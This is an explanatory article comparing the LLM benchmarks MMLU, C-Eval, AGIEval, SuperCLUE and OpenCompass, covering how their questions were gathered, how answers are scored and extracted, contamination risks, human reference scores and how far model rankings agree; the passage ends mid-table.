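# What C-Eval, SuperCLUE, AGIEval, MMLU and OpenCompass measure, and how far their rankings agree

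## The five benchmarks and the terms needed to compare them

MMLU, C-Eval, AGIEval, SuperCLUE and OpenCompass are tools for comparing large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models learn from very large amounts of text how to continue any text they receive. The first four tools are benchmarks, meaning sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, and OpenCompass is a platform for running benchmarks. Results from all five are published on leaderboards, lists of models ordered by score, which matter commercially. Wen Fei (2025), writing for the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced), counted MMLU and SuperCLUE among the once obscure names that are now widely accepted measures of a model's "IQ" and affect its reputation and its maker's valuation. Developers usually advertise a model that tops one list, but the same model may not top the others.

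MMLU is the oldest of the five. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced it because models had reached roughly human scores on earlier language tests within about a year of each test's release. It was meant to measure what a model had learned in training across the subjects that people study. *AGIEval* (Zhong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) uses official admission and qualification exams, in Chinese and English, so that models can be compared with human candidates. *C-EVAL* (Huang, Bai and colleagues, 2023) applies MMLU's format to Chinese exams. *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) was designed to predict which models Chinese users would prefer. *OpenCompass* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Shanghai AI Laboratory's platform, which is older than the paper.

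| Name | Maker | Year of paper | Language | Questions | Scoring | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | UC Berkeley, with Columbia, Chicago and Illinois | 2020 | English | 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects | Accuracy | Measure knowledge gained in training; find blind spots |
| C-Eval | Shanghai Jiao Tong, Tsinghua, Edinburgh and HKUST | 2023 | Chinese | 13,948 four-option questions in 52 subjects | Accuracy | Show developers where models for Chinese users fall short |
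| AGIEval | Microsoft | 2023 | Chinese and English | 8,062 questions in 20 tasks, mostly multiple-choice, some fill-in | Accuracy; exact match for fill-in answers | Compare models with human exam candidates |
| SuperCLUE (2023 edition) | CLUE, with Westlake University | 2023 | Chinese | 600 open-ended questions, 300 multiple-choice counterparts, 9,900 user votes | Win-and-tie rate, plus accuracy | Predict user preference |
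| OpenCompass | Shanghai AI Laboratory | 2026 | Depends on the dataset | Over 100 datasets | Fixed rules, a judging model, or both | Run many benchmarks in one way; publish leaderboards |

The rows describe different kinds of things. MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval are exam benchmarks, meaning fixed sets of exam questions with answers that a program can check. SuperCLUE is a series of tests whose makers change the questions between editions, so a SuperCLUE score means little without its date. The OpenCompass project says it aims to provide software libraries, leaderboards, toolchains and new benchmarks, so it runs tests, publishes rankings and creates tests of its own.

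OpenCompass results are not independent of the others, because the platform's dataset list, *数据集统计* ("dataset statistics"), includes MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval, though not SuperCLUE. If a model leads on MMLU and also leads when OpenCompass runs MMLU, both results come from the same questions. The overlap varies with the leaderboard. The academic leaderboard that Cao and colleagues reproduce averages six tests, including MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, but not MMLU, C-Eval or AGIEval.

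AGIEval, Microsoft's set of exam questions, is easily confused with AGI-Eval, a Chinese evaluation community that publishes its own leaderboards and tests. *Inclusion Arena* (2025), a paper about ranking models by the choices of app users, cites AGI-Eval as a leaderboard site, and the community's *OIBench Dataset* holds 250 olympiad-level programming problems unrelated to Microsoft's questions. The hyphen doesn't reliably separate the two, because people spell the exam set's name in several ways. In November 2026 LLM Reference, a site that collects published scores, tracked 24 models on AGIEval, including an IBM result under the spelling "AGI EVAL". Wizwand's *AGI Eval* page mixes the two, listing exam accuracies next to an "AGI-Eval text-to-image arena". A percentage of correct answers, with the number of worked examples stated beside it, probably refers to Microsoft's set, while a rating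 from an arena, where voters choose between the outputs of two models, does not.

### Why Chinese developers wanted Chinese tests

When Huang and colleagues began work on C-Eval, the best Chinese standard available was CLUE, a collection of older language-processing tasks. Translating an English benchmark was an easier option, and OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 on translated MMLU questions. Huang and colleagues argued that even a flawless translation would not adequately test the knowledge of Chinese history, culture and law that users in China need from a model, because English benchmarks are biased towards the domestic knowledge of the countries that produced them.

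MMLU and C-Eval cover different subjects, so translating one would not reproduce the other. MMLU includes US history, practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and US-style legal problems. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored highest on its US foreign policy questions. C-Eval includes Mao Zedong Thought, modern Chinese history, and the civil service and tour guide exams.

The 2023 results are mixed on whether the difference changes the order of models. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude took the first three places on C-Eval, although none of them was built specifically for Chinese. The order did change further down. Huang and colleagues describe Meta's LLaMA-65B as the open-weight model (one that anyone can download) with the highest MMLU score at the time. On C-Eval it scored 34.7%, behind Tsinghua's GLM-130B at 44.0% and ChatGLM-6B, which is about a tenth the size of LLaMA-65B,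 at 38.9%.

That reversal alone does not prove the argument about content, since LLaMA may just have been weak in Chinese, which a translated test would also have exposed. The breakdown by subject is more informative. ChatGPT beat GLM-130B by 12.3 points in science and engineering but by only 1.1 points in the humanities and 2.2 in social science, where most of the specifically Chinese material is. This pattern would be expected if local knowledge mattered, but also if GLM-130B were just weak at calculation. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same models on a translated MMLU and on C-Eval.

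Later evidence from user votes supports the same conclusion but has a similar limitation. *FlagEval-Arena* (2025) reports results from a voting site for a Chinese audience that differ from those of LM Arena, the best-known site where users vote between two models' answers. The Chinese site also had a different language, mix of models and kind of voter, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one of these. Native exam sets are still in use. The ceval page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, was updated in July 2025 and shows 36,900 downloads.

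### From a question to a score

Accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly. Exam benchmarks are popular in large part because a program can easily measure accuracy by comparing each answer letter with a key, while free text is notoriously hard to grade, as Hendrycks and colleagues noted.

Guessing on a four-option question is right one time in four, so the scale effectively starts at 25%. Over the 14,079 questions in MMLU's test portion, guessing would nearly always score within one percentage point of that. On a single subject with 100 questions, it could easily score anywhere from 17% to 33%, so small differences in one subject are weak evidence. In 2020, the three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, about what guessing would give, and the largest scored 43.9%.

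Suppose a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random from four options on the rest. Its accuracy a is then k + (1 − k)/4, which gives k = (a − 0.25)/0.75. The largest GPT-3 scored 44%, which corresponds to answering about a quarter of the questions without guessing. The formula is idealised, because a model that can rule out two wrong options guesses correctly half the time. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5% on MMLU, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%.

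Some AGIEval questions are fill-in, with no options to guess from, so their floor is close to zero rather than 25%. When GPT-4 had to answer directly, it scored 16.1% on the fill-in mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's college entrance exam. That score is poor but well above chance.

A base model has only learned to continue text, while a chat model has been trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. According to Cao and colleagues, testers usually score a base model by checking which of the possible answers it assigns the highest probability. They let a chat model write a reply, and software then extracts the answer. The same exam can therefore measure slightly different things in base and chat models.

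Scores also depend on the prompt, the text that the model receives. A zero-shot prompt contains only the question and perhaps a line of instruction. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples, often five, before the question. MMLU and C-Eval both set aside five questions per subject to use as examples. Examples once helped considerably, raising the largest GPT-3's score on MMLU from about 37.7% to 43.9%. By 2023 the gain had shrunk, and GPT-4's average on AGIEval rose only from 56.4% to 59.2%. Zhong and colleagues suggest that instruction training had by then taught models to understand what a task required without examples.

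With chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In their zero-shot version, Zhong and colleagues asked the model to think step by step, then gave its explanation back to it and asked for the answer. This raised GPT-4's score from 64.6% to 95.0% on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admission test, but lowered it from 53.3% to 44.7% on the Chinese-language paper of the Gaokao. Two published scores for the same model on the same exam may therefore differ by thirty points because of the prompting method alone.

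A harness is the software that puts questions to a model, extracts its answers and scores them. OpenCompass is a harness with leaderboards attached. For open-ended questions, which have no answer key, a harness can use an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares other models' answers. In the 2023 edition of SuperCLUE, GPT-4 compared two answers to each question, one from the model under test and one from ChatGPT, and picked the better or declared a tie. The resulting win-and-tie rate is also a percentage, but it has no 25% floor from guessing and depends on the opponent, so 60% on SuperCLUE's open questions can't be meaningfully compared with 60% on C-Eval.

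### How to measure agreement between two rankings

Because the benchmarks use different scales, comparing them requires checking whether models that score high on one also score high on another. Three coefficients are commonly used to measure this. Each runs from −1 for exact opposition to 1 for perfect agreement, and is near 0 when there is no such relation.

Pearson's r works on the scores themselves. For models with scores x on one test and y on another, and with x̄ and ȳ as the averages,

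r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

It reaches 1 only if the points lie on a rising straight line. Spearman's rho discards the scores and keeps the ranks. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models,

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

This short form is exact when no two models tie. With ties, one computes Pearson's r on the ranks instead. Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs, n(n − 1)/2.

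An invented example with four models shows how they behave.

| Model | Score on test X | Rank on X | Score on test Y | Rank on Y | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 70 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 74 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 70 | 3 | 60 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 36 | 4 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 2, so rho = 1 − (6 × 2)/(4 × 15) = 0.8. Five of the six pairs are in the same order in both lists and one (A and B) is not, so tau = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. Pearson's r for the same scores is about 0.88. All three are valid, and a tau of 0.67 does not mean weaker agreement than a rho of 0.8 here, since both describe the same two lists.

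When only four models are compared, a rho of 0.8 is weak evidence that two benchmarks agree. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those give a rho of 0.8 or more, so two unrelated tests would agree this well one time in six. Small samples are common in this literature. For example, Xu and colleagues compared eight Chinese models on SuperCLUE's multiple-choice and single-turn open questions and found r = 0.55 and rho = 0.52, neither significantly different from zero.

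The choice of models matters as much as their number. Removing the weak model D from the example lowers rho from 0.8 to 0.5, tau from 0.67 to 0.33 and r from 0.88 to 0.69. Statisticians call this effect, where a correlation shrinks because only models of similar strength remain, range restriction. In a study that mixes very small models with very large ones, nearly all benchmarks will agree. That agreement is little help in choosing between the top two models, which the two tests in the example rank in opposite orders.

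Shared questions inflate the correlation between two benchmarks. If a leaderboard averages six uncorrelated tests with equal spread, its average still correlates with each test at 1/√6, or about 0.41, because each test is a sixth of the total. Real tests are related, so the observed correlation would be higher, but part of it would still be the test's agreement with itself. Any correlation between an OpenCompass average and an exam set included in that average needs to be discounted for this overlap.

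## How MMLU, C-Eval and AGIEval were assembled

MMLU's questions are largely free practice material, C-Eval's come mostly from mock and local exams, and AGIEval's come from official exam papers. The source affects how likely a question is to have been in a model's training data, and whether it makes sense to compare the model's score with a person's.

### MMLU

Graduate and undergraduate students collected MMLU's questions by hand from free online sources. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, these included practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), an admission test for graduate schools. Other questions came from undergraduate courses or material for readers of Oxford University Press books. The moral scenarios task also draws on ETHICS, an older dataset that Hendrycks and others built to test whether models can predict common moral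 judgements about everyday situations.

MMLU has 57 tasks, each covering one subject, sometimes at a particular level. Psychology, for example, has two tasks. The high school task has questions like those in the Advanced Placement exams that American pupils take, and the professional task uses practice questions for an exam for practising psychologists.

Hendrycks and colleagues sorted MMLU's tasks into humanities, social science, STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and "Other". The "Other" group holds subjects that fitted nowhere else or that didn't have thousands of free questions online. It combines professional medicine with marketing, accounting and a task on global facts, such as poverty figures for different countries over time, so a model's average on it doesn't correspond to any recognisable field.

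Difficulty varies widely too. One high school mathematics item asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26 and so on up to 100, with 75, 76, 22 and 23 as the options. The answer is 76, because both ends count, but anyone who just subtracts 25 from 100 will choose 75. A professional medicine item describes a man who bled during thyroid surgery and had low blood calcium afterwards. To answer it, a model has to identify which blood vessel the surgeons damaged.

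Hendrycks and colleagues divided the questions into three parts. The development set has 285 questions used as solved examples, the validation set has 1,540 for choosing settings, and the test set has 14,079 that produce the published scores. These add up to 15,904, four short of the stated 15,908, a difference too small to matter for any score. Every subject has at least 100 test questions and the average is about 247, so the test for a single subject is longer than most exams for people.

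MMLU's answers are public, so anyone can score a model without asking permission. This helped MMLU spread, but it also means the questions and answers can appear together in training data.

Zhong and colleagues, who built AGIEval, later objected that MMLU's sources were not explicit and might not be of professional quality. The first part of the objection is too strong, because Hendrycks and colleagues name several sources and say which exams some of the tasks drew on. But they describe the sources by kind and don't trace each question to its origin. On quality, practice questions haven't necessarily gone through the checks that an examining board applies to a real exam, and other researchers have since found wrong answers in MMLU's answer key.

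### C-Eval

For C-Eval, Huang and colleagues took every standard subject in Chinese middle and high schools except English and middle school Chinese, whose exam is mostly writing. The 25 college subjects cover all 13 categories of undergraduate degree in the Ministry of Education's catalogue. Another 12 subjects come from the national directory of vocational qualifications and include the exams for physicians, tax accountants, fire engineers and tour guides.

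| Level | Subjects | Questions | Share of C-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle school | 7 | 1,409 | 10% |
| High school | 8 | 1,594 | 11% |
| College | 25 | 6,249 | 45% |
| Professional | 12 | 4,696 | 34% |

More than three quarters of C-Eval's questions are at college or professional level. STEM has 4,495 questions in 20 subjects, social science has 2,845 in 10, and the humanities have 2,676 in 11. A catch-all group, like the one in MMLU, has the other 3,932 questions in 11 subjects. It includes medicine, accountancy and the civil service exam, so the STEM score leaves out a good deal of C-Eval's scientific content.

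Huang and colleagues deliberately avoided national exam papers when they built C-Eval. Papers such as the Gaokao circulate widely online, so models may well have been trained on them, a problem known as contamination. Huang and colleagues instead used mock exams and small local exams, such as those from particular high schools. Some of the college questions come from past papers that students at leading Chinese universities had shared. Most of the material was in PDF or Word files, which Huang and colleagues expected to lower the risk further because the questions did not exist online as plain, structured text.

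About 2,000 of C-Eval's questions are mock questions for the national graduate entrance exam. Huang and colleagues got permission to use them from Weipu, a website that doesn't offer them to the general public. They make up about a seventh of C-Eval and nearly a third of its college questions, though the paper describes them as a minor fraction of that level. In 2023, these were probably the questions models were least likely to have seen. However, mock exams can reuse questions from official papers, so a question obtained from Weipu may have first appeared elsewhere. Contamination tests are needed to check whether the precautions worked.

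Huang and colleagues extracted the text from the files automatically where possible and otherwise by hand. For many science subjects, they retyped the formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. They then removed duplicates and checked the questions in several rounds.

Huang and colleagues also made every question fit a four-option format. Most questions already had four options. They discarded questions with fewer and randomly deleted wrong options from those with more. Random guessing therefore scores 25% on average in every subject. Deleting options also makes some questions easier than the originals, because a guess among five options succeeds 20% of the time and the deleted option may have been the most tempting one. This means a pass mark from the original exam would not carry over exactly.

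In one high school chemistry item, mixing a strong acid of pH 2 with a strong alkali of pH 13 gives a solution of pH 11 at 25 °C. The model has to choose the ratio of acid to alkali by volume from 11:1, 9:1, 1:11 and 1:9. With x volumes of acid and y of alkali, the hydroxide left after the reaction is 0.1y − 0.01x. At pH 11 this must equal 0.001(x + y), so x:y = 9:1.

The dataset includes this working because the question is from the development set, whose questions come with explanations for use in chain-of-thought prompts. GPT-4 drafted the explanations, and Huang and colleagues revised them. GPT-4 was also one of the models tested, so it may have had a slight advantage from seeing examples in a style similar to its own. This would affect only results that use these explanations.

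#### The withheld test answers

Besides the 260 development questions, C-Eval has 1,346 for validation and 12,342 for testing. Huang and colleagues published the answers to the development and validation questions but not to the test questions. To get a test score, a developer runs the model, uploads a file of its answer choices and receives the accuracy. Huang and colleagues withheld the test answers to keep the test fair even if a web crawler later collected the questions, because a model could then memorise the wording but not the official answers.

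Developers who submitted results could see their score before choosing whether to put it on the public leaderboard, so the leaderboard probably favours results they were pleased with.

C-Eval's upload page was still online in November 2025, with a limit of five submissions a day and ten stored records per user. According to the page, results took a second or two and included a breakdown by subject. The daily limit slows down anyone who tries to recover the correct answers by changing a few answer letters between submissions and comparing the subject scores.

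The test answers had apparently not been released by then either. According to C-Eval's code repository, the labels were still private in November 2025, and users were directed to the upload page. The project's home page, from Huang and colleagues, was online in June 2026 and did not mention a release. This does not prove that the scoring server still works, since the web pages could stay online long after the server stopped.

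Many testers avoid the upload by using the validation questions, whose answers are public. C-Eval's repository explains how to do this with lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used open-source tool. Results from 2023 suggest that this is reasonable for ranking models. When Huang and colleagues tested 11 models without examples, the validation and test rankings differed only in that ChatGPT and Claude-v1.3 swapped second and third place (Spearman's rho 0.99, Kendall's tau 0.96).

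The scores agree less closely. GPT-4 got 66.7% on validation and 66.4% on the test, but LLaMA-65B got 38.6% and 34.7%. For a model that answers about half the questions correctly, the margin of sampling error is nearly three percentage points either way on the 1,346 validation questions, compared with about one on the full test. A two-point gap between two models' C-Eval scores therefore means little if both scores come from the validation set, and even less if one comes from validation and the other from the test. Each subject has only about 26 validation questions, so Huang and colleagues advise against reading much into the score on any one subject.

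#### C-Eval Hard

Huang and colleagues also report separate results for C-Eval Hard, a subset of eight subjects that demand more calculation and reasoning: advanced mathematics, discrete mathematics, probability and statistics, college physics, college chemistry, and high school mathematics, physics and chemistry. They selected whole subjects rather than individual questions, so the subset includes the fairly routine acid and alkali problem above.

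A harder example, from advanced mathematics, is to integrate (x² + 1) dy dz − 2y dz dx + 3z dx dy over the outer surface of the solid bounded by the plane 2x + y + 2z = 2 and the three coordinate planes. The divergence theorem turns an integral over a closed surface into one over the volume inside, which here is the integral of 2x + 1. The 1 contributes the solid's volume, 1/3, and the 2x contributes 1/6, so the answer is 1/2.

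In 2023, C-Eval Hard separated the strongest models from the rest. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 53.3%, Claude-v1.3 37.6% and ChatGPT 36.7%. The other eight models scored between 24.4% and 32.1%, close to what guessing would give, so the differences among them are weak evidence that one reasons better than another.

#### CMMLU and M3KE

C-Eval was one of several Chinese exam sets that appeared in 2023. The other widely used one is CMMLU, named as a Chinese counterpart to MMLU. CMMLU has 11,528 four-option questions in 67 subjects. These include ordinary academic subjects and specifically Chinese ones such as food culture and driving rules, so it tests everyday local knowledge as well as what people learn for professional exams.

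Liu, Jin and colleagues (2023) collected the 20,477 four-option questions in *M3KE* from public websites. The 71 tasks start at primary school level and include traditional Chinese medicine, religion, dance and film. They used entrance exam questions wherever possible because they considered these better in quality and coverage, whereas C-Eval treated official exam questions as a contamination risk. Both views are reasonable, but a set of old exam questions can't fully satisfy both.

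### AGIEval

Zhong and colleagues built AGIEval from official exams with many candidates, about 12 million a year for the Gaokao and 1.7 million for the SAT. Questions from such exams may already be in models' training data. Huang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in C-Eval, and they cite AGIEval as an example of a benchmark that uses exact questions from national exams.

Zhong and colleagues collected less than a third of the questions themselves. The rest came from existing datasets.

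| Exam | Tasks | Questions | Language label | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaokao | 9 | 2,080 | Chinese | New collection from public web sources |
| SAT | 2 | 426 | English | New collection from public web sources |
| Chinese lawyer qualification | 2 | 2,000 | Chinese | JEC-QA |
| US law school admission (LSAT) | 3 | 1,000 | English | Earlier LSAT datasets |
| Chinese civil service | 1 | 651 | Chinese | LogiQA |
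| Chinese civil service, translated | 1 | 651 | English | LogiQA |
| GRE and GMAT (US graduate and business school admission) | 1 | 254 | English | AQuA-RAT |
| US mathematics competitions (AMC and AIME) | 1 | 1,000 | English | MATH |

LogiQA, JEC-QA, MATH and AQuA-RAT supply 4,556 of AGIEval's questions, or 57%. Including the LSAT material brings the number of reused questions to 5,556, or 69%. A leaderboard that averages AGIEval with MATH, for example, can count some of the same competition problems twice.

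Reuse also creates a contamination risk, most clearly with JEC-QA. Its test set was private, so Zhong and colleagues put the first 1,000 training examples of each of its two question types into AGIEval's test set. A developer who had used the JEC-QA training set as intended would therefore have trained a model on AGIEval questions and their answers.

Some of AGIEval's 8,062 questions appear in both languages, because the English LogiQA questions are translations of the Chinese ones. Counting each pair once leaves 7,411. Both versions of a question have the same content, so the pairs can also be used to test the effect of language. When GPT-4 answered directly, it scored 58.8% on the Chinese originals and 49.3% on the translations. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it scored 57.5% and 57.8%. The gap disappeared with a different prompt, so it can't simply reflect how well GPT-4 knows the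 two languages.

The AGIEval tasks labelled Chinese hold 4,731 questions, or 59% of the total. That figure includes 306 from the Gaokao's English paper, which tests Chinese pupils on English texts. EvalScope, another harness, lists that paper among the English tasks, which lowers the Chinese share to 55%. Two published "Chinese AGIEval" averages may therefore not cover the same tasks.

AGIEval covers a narrower range of subjects than the names of its exams suggest. It takes only logical reasoning questions from China's civil service exam, and its LSAT questions test reasoning and reading and require no knowledge of law. Chinese legal questions make up a quarter of the benchmark, and mathematics makes up nearly another quarter. AGIEval has no task for medicine, engineering or economics, all of which C-Eval covers. A difference between a model's scores on AGIEval and C-Eval may therefore reflect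 the subject mix as much as the difficulty or the language.

Zhong and colleagues removed every question that would need an expert to mark it, such as an essay. The remaining questions are multiple-choice, apart from 118 fill-in questions from Gaokao mathematics and the 1,000 MATH problems. In one multiple-choice question, written in Chinese, the candidate must find the intersection of two sets, all numbers from 1 upwards and all numbers between −1 and 2. The answer is the numbers from 1 up to but not including 2. The wrong options include all numbers above −1, the union of the two sets, which would attract a candidate who confused the symbols.

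#### Version 1.1

Zhong and colleagues have since replaced the dataset with version 1.1, which has Gaokao questions from 2023 in chemistry, biology and physics, corrects annotation errors, and leaves the English tasks unchanged. Every multiple-choice question now has exactly one correct answer, whereas some JEC-QA and Gaokao physics questions in the first version had several. Four options allow 15 combinations of one or more letters, so guessing at random among them would be right only about 7% of the time. ChatGPT's early scores of 21.1% and 22.0% on the two JEC-QA tasks are therefore not necessarily worse than chance, even though they are below the 25% expected from guessing when each question has one correct answer.

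Results from the old and new versions of AGIEval still appear side by side. In the project's zero-shot leaderboard for the whole benchmark, asterisks mark 12 of the 14 entries as version 1.0 results. EvalScope still lists JEC-QA and Gaokao physics as tasks with multiple answers, as in the old version. An AGIEval score is therefore hard to interpret without its version number, especially for the Chinese tasks, where the changes are.

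The leaderboard's averages are also easy to misread. With examples in the prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 71.4% on the English part and 71.9% on the Chinese part, but 69.0% overall. This is probably because the English and Chinese scores cover only multiple-choice tasks, while the overall score also includes fill-in mathematics.

### What the human scores refer to

C-Eval has no human reference score comparable to those for MMLU and AGIEval. Huang and colleagues compare models with one another and with random guessing, so a score of 66% doesn't show whether a model would pass the underlying exams. The human scores for MMLU and AGIEval, though, don't come simply from people answering the same questions as the models.

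The lower of MMLU's two figures, 34.5%, is the score of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. By the guessing formula given earlier, this corresponds to knowing the answer to about one question in eight, which mainly confirms that most of MMLU requires study.

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated expert accuracy on MMLU at 89.8%. Where they had data for the exams behind a task, they used the accuracy of a candidate at the 95th percentile, which was about 87% for the US medical licensing exams that supply the professional medicine task. Where they had no such data, they made an educated guess. The figure describes an imaginary panel with a very strong candidate for every subject, so no single person would be expected to reach it. It also assumes that these candidates would do as well on MMLU's practice questions as on the real exams, and that the answer key is right.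 A score a point or two above or below 89.8% therefore doesn't show whether a model is better or worse than experts.

AGIEval's human scores average 67 for typical candidates and 91 for top ones. For LogiQA, JEC-QA and MATH, Zhong and colleagues took human results from the papers that introduced those datasets. For most other tasks, they took the scores of a median candidate and a candidate in the top 1%, and rescaled them to a maximum of 100.

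Rescaled marks differ from the share of questions answered correctly. SAT section scores run from 200 to 800, so the human average of 66 corresponds to about 530 points, and a candidate who got everything wrong would still receive 25. All three LSAT tasks have the same human average, 56, and both SAT tasks have 66, which hides any difference in how hard people find the sections. GPT-4's direct answers ranged from 35.2% on the LSAT's analytical reasoning to 85.9% on its reading comprehension, so whether it appears to beat the average candidate depends on the section.

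The Gaokao comparison has a further mismatch. The average candidate's mark in Chinese, which Zhong and colleagues put at 65, presumably covers the whole paper, including the essay and other written answers, while GPT-4's 53.3% covers only the questions that a program could mark. Zhong and colleagues call the human figures a useful approximation that doesn't capture the full range of candidates' skills. The figures are good enough to show that GPT-4 was far below the top candidates in Gaokao physics in 2023, with 39.0% against 94, but too rough to show which did better when model and human scores are within a few points of each other.

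## From a model's answer to an accuracy figure

An exam score depends on how the harness marks each reply as right or wrong and how it averages the results. Either choice can change a score by more than the gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

### One question scored in different ways

In the MMLU question about how many numbers are in the list from 25 to 100, the right answer, 76, is option B. Hendrycks and colleagues ended each prompt with "Answer:". GPT-3, like any language model, gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The researchers compared only the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

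Suppose a model gives 50% probability to the word "There", 20% to B, 15% to A and less to C and D. If it generated text freely, it would probably start with "There", but the harness compares only the four letters and takes B as the answer. If B is correct, the model gets credit even if it only slightly prefers B to the other letters. This method always produces an answer, which suits base models, but the model can't reason before answering, and the harness needs access to the probabilities.

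Many commercial models don't provide their probabilities. Partly for this reason, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) told models to write the answer letter instead when testing them on *INCLUDE-2.0*, a set of exam questions in 91 languages. They acknowledge that the scores then depend on both knowledge and the ability to follow formatting instructions, but argue that a useful model often needs that ability anyway.

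For C-Eval, Huang and colleagues let models write a reply and searched it with regular expressions, text patterns such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. A model that replies "Both ends count, so there are 76 numbers" has solved the problem, but a search for a letter finds nothing. A looser rule that takes the last standalone capital letter would misread "B, because A leaves out one end" as an answer of A.

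AGIEval's two-step chain-of-thought method makes the final answer easier to find, because the second request ends with "The answer is:" and the reply is usually short. Models score higher when their explanations lead them to the right option, but a poor explanation can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without one. Zhong and colleagues gave models the SAT reading questions without the passages. GPT-4 scored 51.0% on these when it answered directly and 25.2% when it reasoned first, perhaps because reasoning led it to detect the missing passage and stop guessing.

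EvalScope instead runs AGIEval with a single request, instructing the model to think step by step and put its answer letter on the last line. An AGIEval score "with reasoning" may therefore come from either procedure.

For fill-in questions, AGIEval uses exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is the same as the stored answer. If the question about the list were a fill-in item, "76" would be correct, but "76 numbers" could fail. A reply of 0.5 could also fail where the key has 1/2, unless the harness converts one form into the other.

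Exact-match scoring may explain a result from 2023. On the Gaokao's multiple-choice mathematics questions, ChatGPT scored 36.5% and Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, scored 28.2%. On the fill-in questions, ChatGPT scored 7.6% and Text-Davinci-003 scored 17.0%, which fell to 4.2% when it had to reason first. Extra words around correct answers could produce this pattern, but so could bad reasoning. The sample was also small, with 118 fill-in questions, so 17.0% is 20 correct answers.

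### When the harness can't find an answer

Huang and colleagues say they could extract an answer in nearly all cases, but they did not report zero-shot chain-of-thought results because the replies followed no fixed pattern and the answers were often hard to extract. They also left Bloomz-mt and Chinese-Alpaca-13B out of the five-shot chain-of-thought results because both often failed to reach a final answer.

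The results for individual subjects suggest that extraction sometimes failed elsewhere too. With five examples and no written reasoning, ChatGLM-6B scored 3.5% in advanced mathematics and 3.4% in middle school mathematics. Both scores are far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the harness probably couldn't extract a letter from most of these replies. With written reasoning, the scores rose to 23.1% and 20.3%, close to 25%.

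ChatGLM-6B's direct answers in the 20 STEM subjects average 23.2% in this breakdown but 30.4% in Huang and colleagues' main results for the same setting. The two figures probably come from different runs or different extraction rules. A seven-point difference within one paper is a good reason to publish the raw replies along with the scores.

Answer extraction is usually more reliable in recent work, but harnesses treat missing answers differently. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) covers 345,600 replies to translated MMLU questions. Only 1.5% had no extractable letter, and no model exceeded 4.2%. The researchers counted these replies as wrong. *ABCD* (2026), which uses MMLU-Pro, replaces a missing answer with a random one. On a four-option test, this would add about one percentage point to the score of a model with 4%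 of its answers missing.

A language model can also extract the answers. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) used GPT-4o mini to read the chosen letter from each reply, with a pattern search as a fallback. This handles unusual wording better but adds another model that can make mistakes. The translated MMLU study first used an LLM judge to mark the answers, then switched to matching letters after a human check showed that the judge accepted too many wrong answers.

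Extraction failures can be much more common outside English. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) improved its extraction of Korean answers until extraction failed on less than 15% of replies for every model, and concluded that extraction was unlikely to be the main reason models ranked differently in Korean and English. That may be right, but a failure rate near 15% would still be large compared with the score gaps between most neighbouring models.

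Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, tested how much the extraction rule matters for reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering. They applied five rules, one of which required a change to the prompt, to MMLU replies from five open-weight models. A strict rule that looked for phrases such as "answer is X" ranked Qwen3-8B first, Qwen3-32B second and Qwen3-14B third. A version that accepted more phrasings swapped the 8B and 14B models, and also swapped the bottom two models. The squared rank differences sum to 10, so Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 1 − (6 × 10)/(5 × 24) = 0.5.

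Jo and colleagues then added a second step, in which they gave each model its own reasoning back, followed by "Answer:", much as Zhong and colleagues had done in 2023. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 82.1% under its best extraction rule to 87.1%, and it moved ahead of Qwen3-14B, which rose from 83.8% to 85.0%. Jo and colleagues consider this ranking more plausible because the larger model comes first, but that isn't strong evidence by itself, since a larger model can be worse at some tasks. Their human check is better evidence, because in 300 cases where the two methods disagreed, people reading the reasoning sided with the second-step answer far more often than with the extracted one.

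### How prompts changed the C-Eval ranking

Huang and colleagues' 2023 results show how much the order of models depends on the prompt. Ranks are in brackets, and the last two columns rank only the nine models with chain-of-thought results.

| Model | Zero-shot, % | Five-shot, % | Zero-shot rank among nine | Five-shot chain of thought, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.4 (1) | 68.7 (1) | 1 | 68.3 (1) |
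| ChatGPT | 51.0 (2) | 54.4 (2) | 2 | 50.0 (3) |
| Claude-v1.3 | 50.5 (3) | 54.2 (3) | 3 | 54.2 (2) |
| Bloomz-mt | 44.3 (4) | 39.0 (6) | – | – |
| GLM-130B | 44.0 (5) | 40.3 (5) | 4 | 28.8 (8) |
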